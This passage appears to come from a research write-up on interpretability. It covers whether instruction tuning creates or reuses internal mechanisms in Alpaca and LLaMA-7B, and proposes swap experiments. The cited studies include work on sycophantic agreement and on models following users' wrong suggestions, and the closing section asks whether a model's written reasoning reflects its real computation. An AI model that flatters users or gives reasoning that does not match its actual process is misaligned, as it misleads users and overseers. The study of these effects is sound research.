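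Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report that a base model already forms these representations, but that they can select the later processing only after instruction tuning. If that holds for Alpaca, tuning may have taught it when to compare prices rather than how.

### Whether instruction tuning built the mechanism

The Alpaca study doesn't show whether the two boolean variables came from LLaMA's original training on ordinary text, from the 52,000 instruction examples, or from both, because Wu and colleagues never searched LLaMA-7B, Alpaca's base model. They did search a LLaMA with random weights, but that shows only that the variables required some training.

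Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) provide the most relevant older evidence in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, which starts from the same LLaMA-7B. Their task describes seven boxes, each holding one object, and asks what a particular box contains. They found 72 attention heads that were enough for LLaMA to reach its usual accuracy when they replaced every other head's output with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three models made by training LLaMA further.

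| Model | Further training | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of 72 heads got almost nothing right. The original 72 therefore kept their role after further training, and in the two arithmetic models they did better than the whole of LLaMA. Those two models also used additional heads. Prakash and colleagues searched each model separately and found sets of 175 heads that included most of the original 72. Vicuna, which is the closest to Alpaca because it was also trained to respond to users, hardly changed.

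Fine-tuning may do more when the base model is weak at the task. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) used mathematical tasks that the models did badly before fine-tuning and better afterwards. New circuits (sets of connected components that produce a behaviour) appeared after fine-tuning, mostly through changes in the connections between components.

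Studies from 2026 that compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions mostly find that the tuned models reuse the base models' mechanisms. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave three pairs of models false statements, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, to test whether they would follow the prompt or their stored knowledge. The base models followed short false statements in 65 to 87% of cases, and the tuned models in 22 to 37%. Yet eight or nine of the ten most important attention heads were the same before and after tuning. The connections changed more, with 28 to 38 of the top 50 unchanged.

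*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found a similar overlap for anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. Base and tuned versions shared about 65% of their most important connections. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the ten strongest early heads in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Selecting heads by their strength after tuning exaggerates the increase, but the trend across all the early heads was also towards a stronger effect.

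*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examines how models respond when a user suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In three tuned models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the suggestion undid 69 to 92% of the mistakes it caused. Replacing some of these heads' weights with the base model's barely changed how often tuned models followed a suggestion, so tuning can't have stored the behaviour in those weights.

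Their comparison of prompt formats is especially relevant to Alpaca. In chat format, most base models rarely answered correctly even without a suggestion, so they seemed not to have the bias. In plain text, the same models often followed wrong suggestions. Training the Llama-3.1-8B base on about 200 general assistant examples, none containing suggestions, made it follow them in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. A mechanism can therefore exist in a base model and appear only when the prompt has the right format.

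Number comparison may be another example. Yuchi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, the successor to Alpaca's base model, on pairs of numbers in different notations, such as $5.7 \times 10^2$ and 580. A probe identified the larger number from the model's hidden states 98% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 51% of the time, and it nearly always chose the second number. Training the model on such questions raised its accuracy to 94%.

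This evidence makes it more likely that LLaMA-7B could already compare amounts and that tuning mainly led Alpaca to do so when an instruction required it. But none of these studies used price tagging, and the overlap figures don't rule out important changes in how the parts connect.

### Running the search on both models

A direct test would be to run Boundless DAS on LLaMA-7B and Alpaca with the same prompts. Sasaki and colleagues did part of this for quantities with units, and found that the same pair of variables scored highest in Qwen3-4B and its base model. But they trained a new rotation for each model, so their result doesn't show whether the variables have the same form in both.

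The experiment would first need prompts that LLaMA can answer. LLaMA might do badly with Alpaca's template, so the experiment should also use plain-text prompts with a few solved examples. Unless both models are reasonably accurate, a low IIA for LLaMA would be weak evidence about its internal variables.

The next step would be to exchange the learned subspaces, using each model's rotation for swaps within the other. Alpaca's weights began as LLaMA's, so a direction may well have the same meaning in both models.

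| Result of swaps in LLaMA-7B | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Alpaca's subspace works unchanged | LLaMA already had the variable in much the same form |
| Only a newly trained subspace works | LLaMA had the variable, but tuning changed its form |
| Swaps work only when the prompt includes solved examples | Tuning changed when the network makes the comparison |
| No subspace works, although LLaMA answers well | LLaMA uses another procedure, or the search failed |

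A third kind of swap would use both models. LLaMA would process the source prompt, and its lower-bound value would replace Alpaca's on the base prompt. Prakash and colleagues swapped the values of whole components between models, and found that values from the fine-tuned models improved LLaMA's performance on the box task. If the lower-bound swap worked, it would mean that Alpaca's later layers can use LLaMA's version of the variable.

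Each exchange would need several random seeds, because a learned subspace can include accidental directions that work in only one model. Running three seeds at two sites in both models would still take only about 18 hours on one A100 at the study's speed, for a total of 12 searches.

### From a single token to written reasoning

Alpaca answers with a single token, so it has to finish any intermediate steps before it writes anything. Models that reason at length can write down an intermediate result and read it back later. Sasaki and colleagues looked at some answers from one such model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. It often converted the units explicitly, sometimes in both directions. For easy comparisons, it sometimes just noted that one quantity was much larger.

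The Alpaca case may still help explain individual steps in a model's written reasoning. When a model writes that a price is "above" or "below" a bound, it chooses that word much as Alpaca chooses Yes or No, and it may compute a similar variable just before. The case offers no evidence on how a model decides which step to take next, whether it notices a mistake, or whether its written reasoning matches the computation behind its answer.

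The method would also be harder to apply, because swaps require matching positions in the base and the source, and two pieces of written reasoning usually differ in length and order. Sasaki and colleagues add that the information needed for a comparison may be spread over many of the written tokens, so it is unclear where to search.

A small extension of the price-tagging task could be a first test of whether a model relies on the reasoning it writes. The model would write one fixed sentence for each comparison and then answer. Researchers could swap the lower-bound variable just before the word "above" or "below", and separately change only that word in the finished text. If changing the word altered the final answer but a swap that left the word unchanged did not, the model would be relying on what it had written. If neither altered the answer, the model would probably be comparing the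 amounts again before answering.
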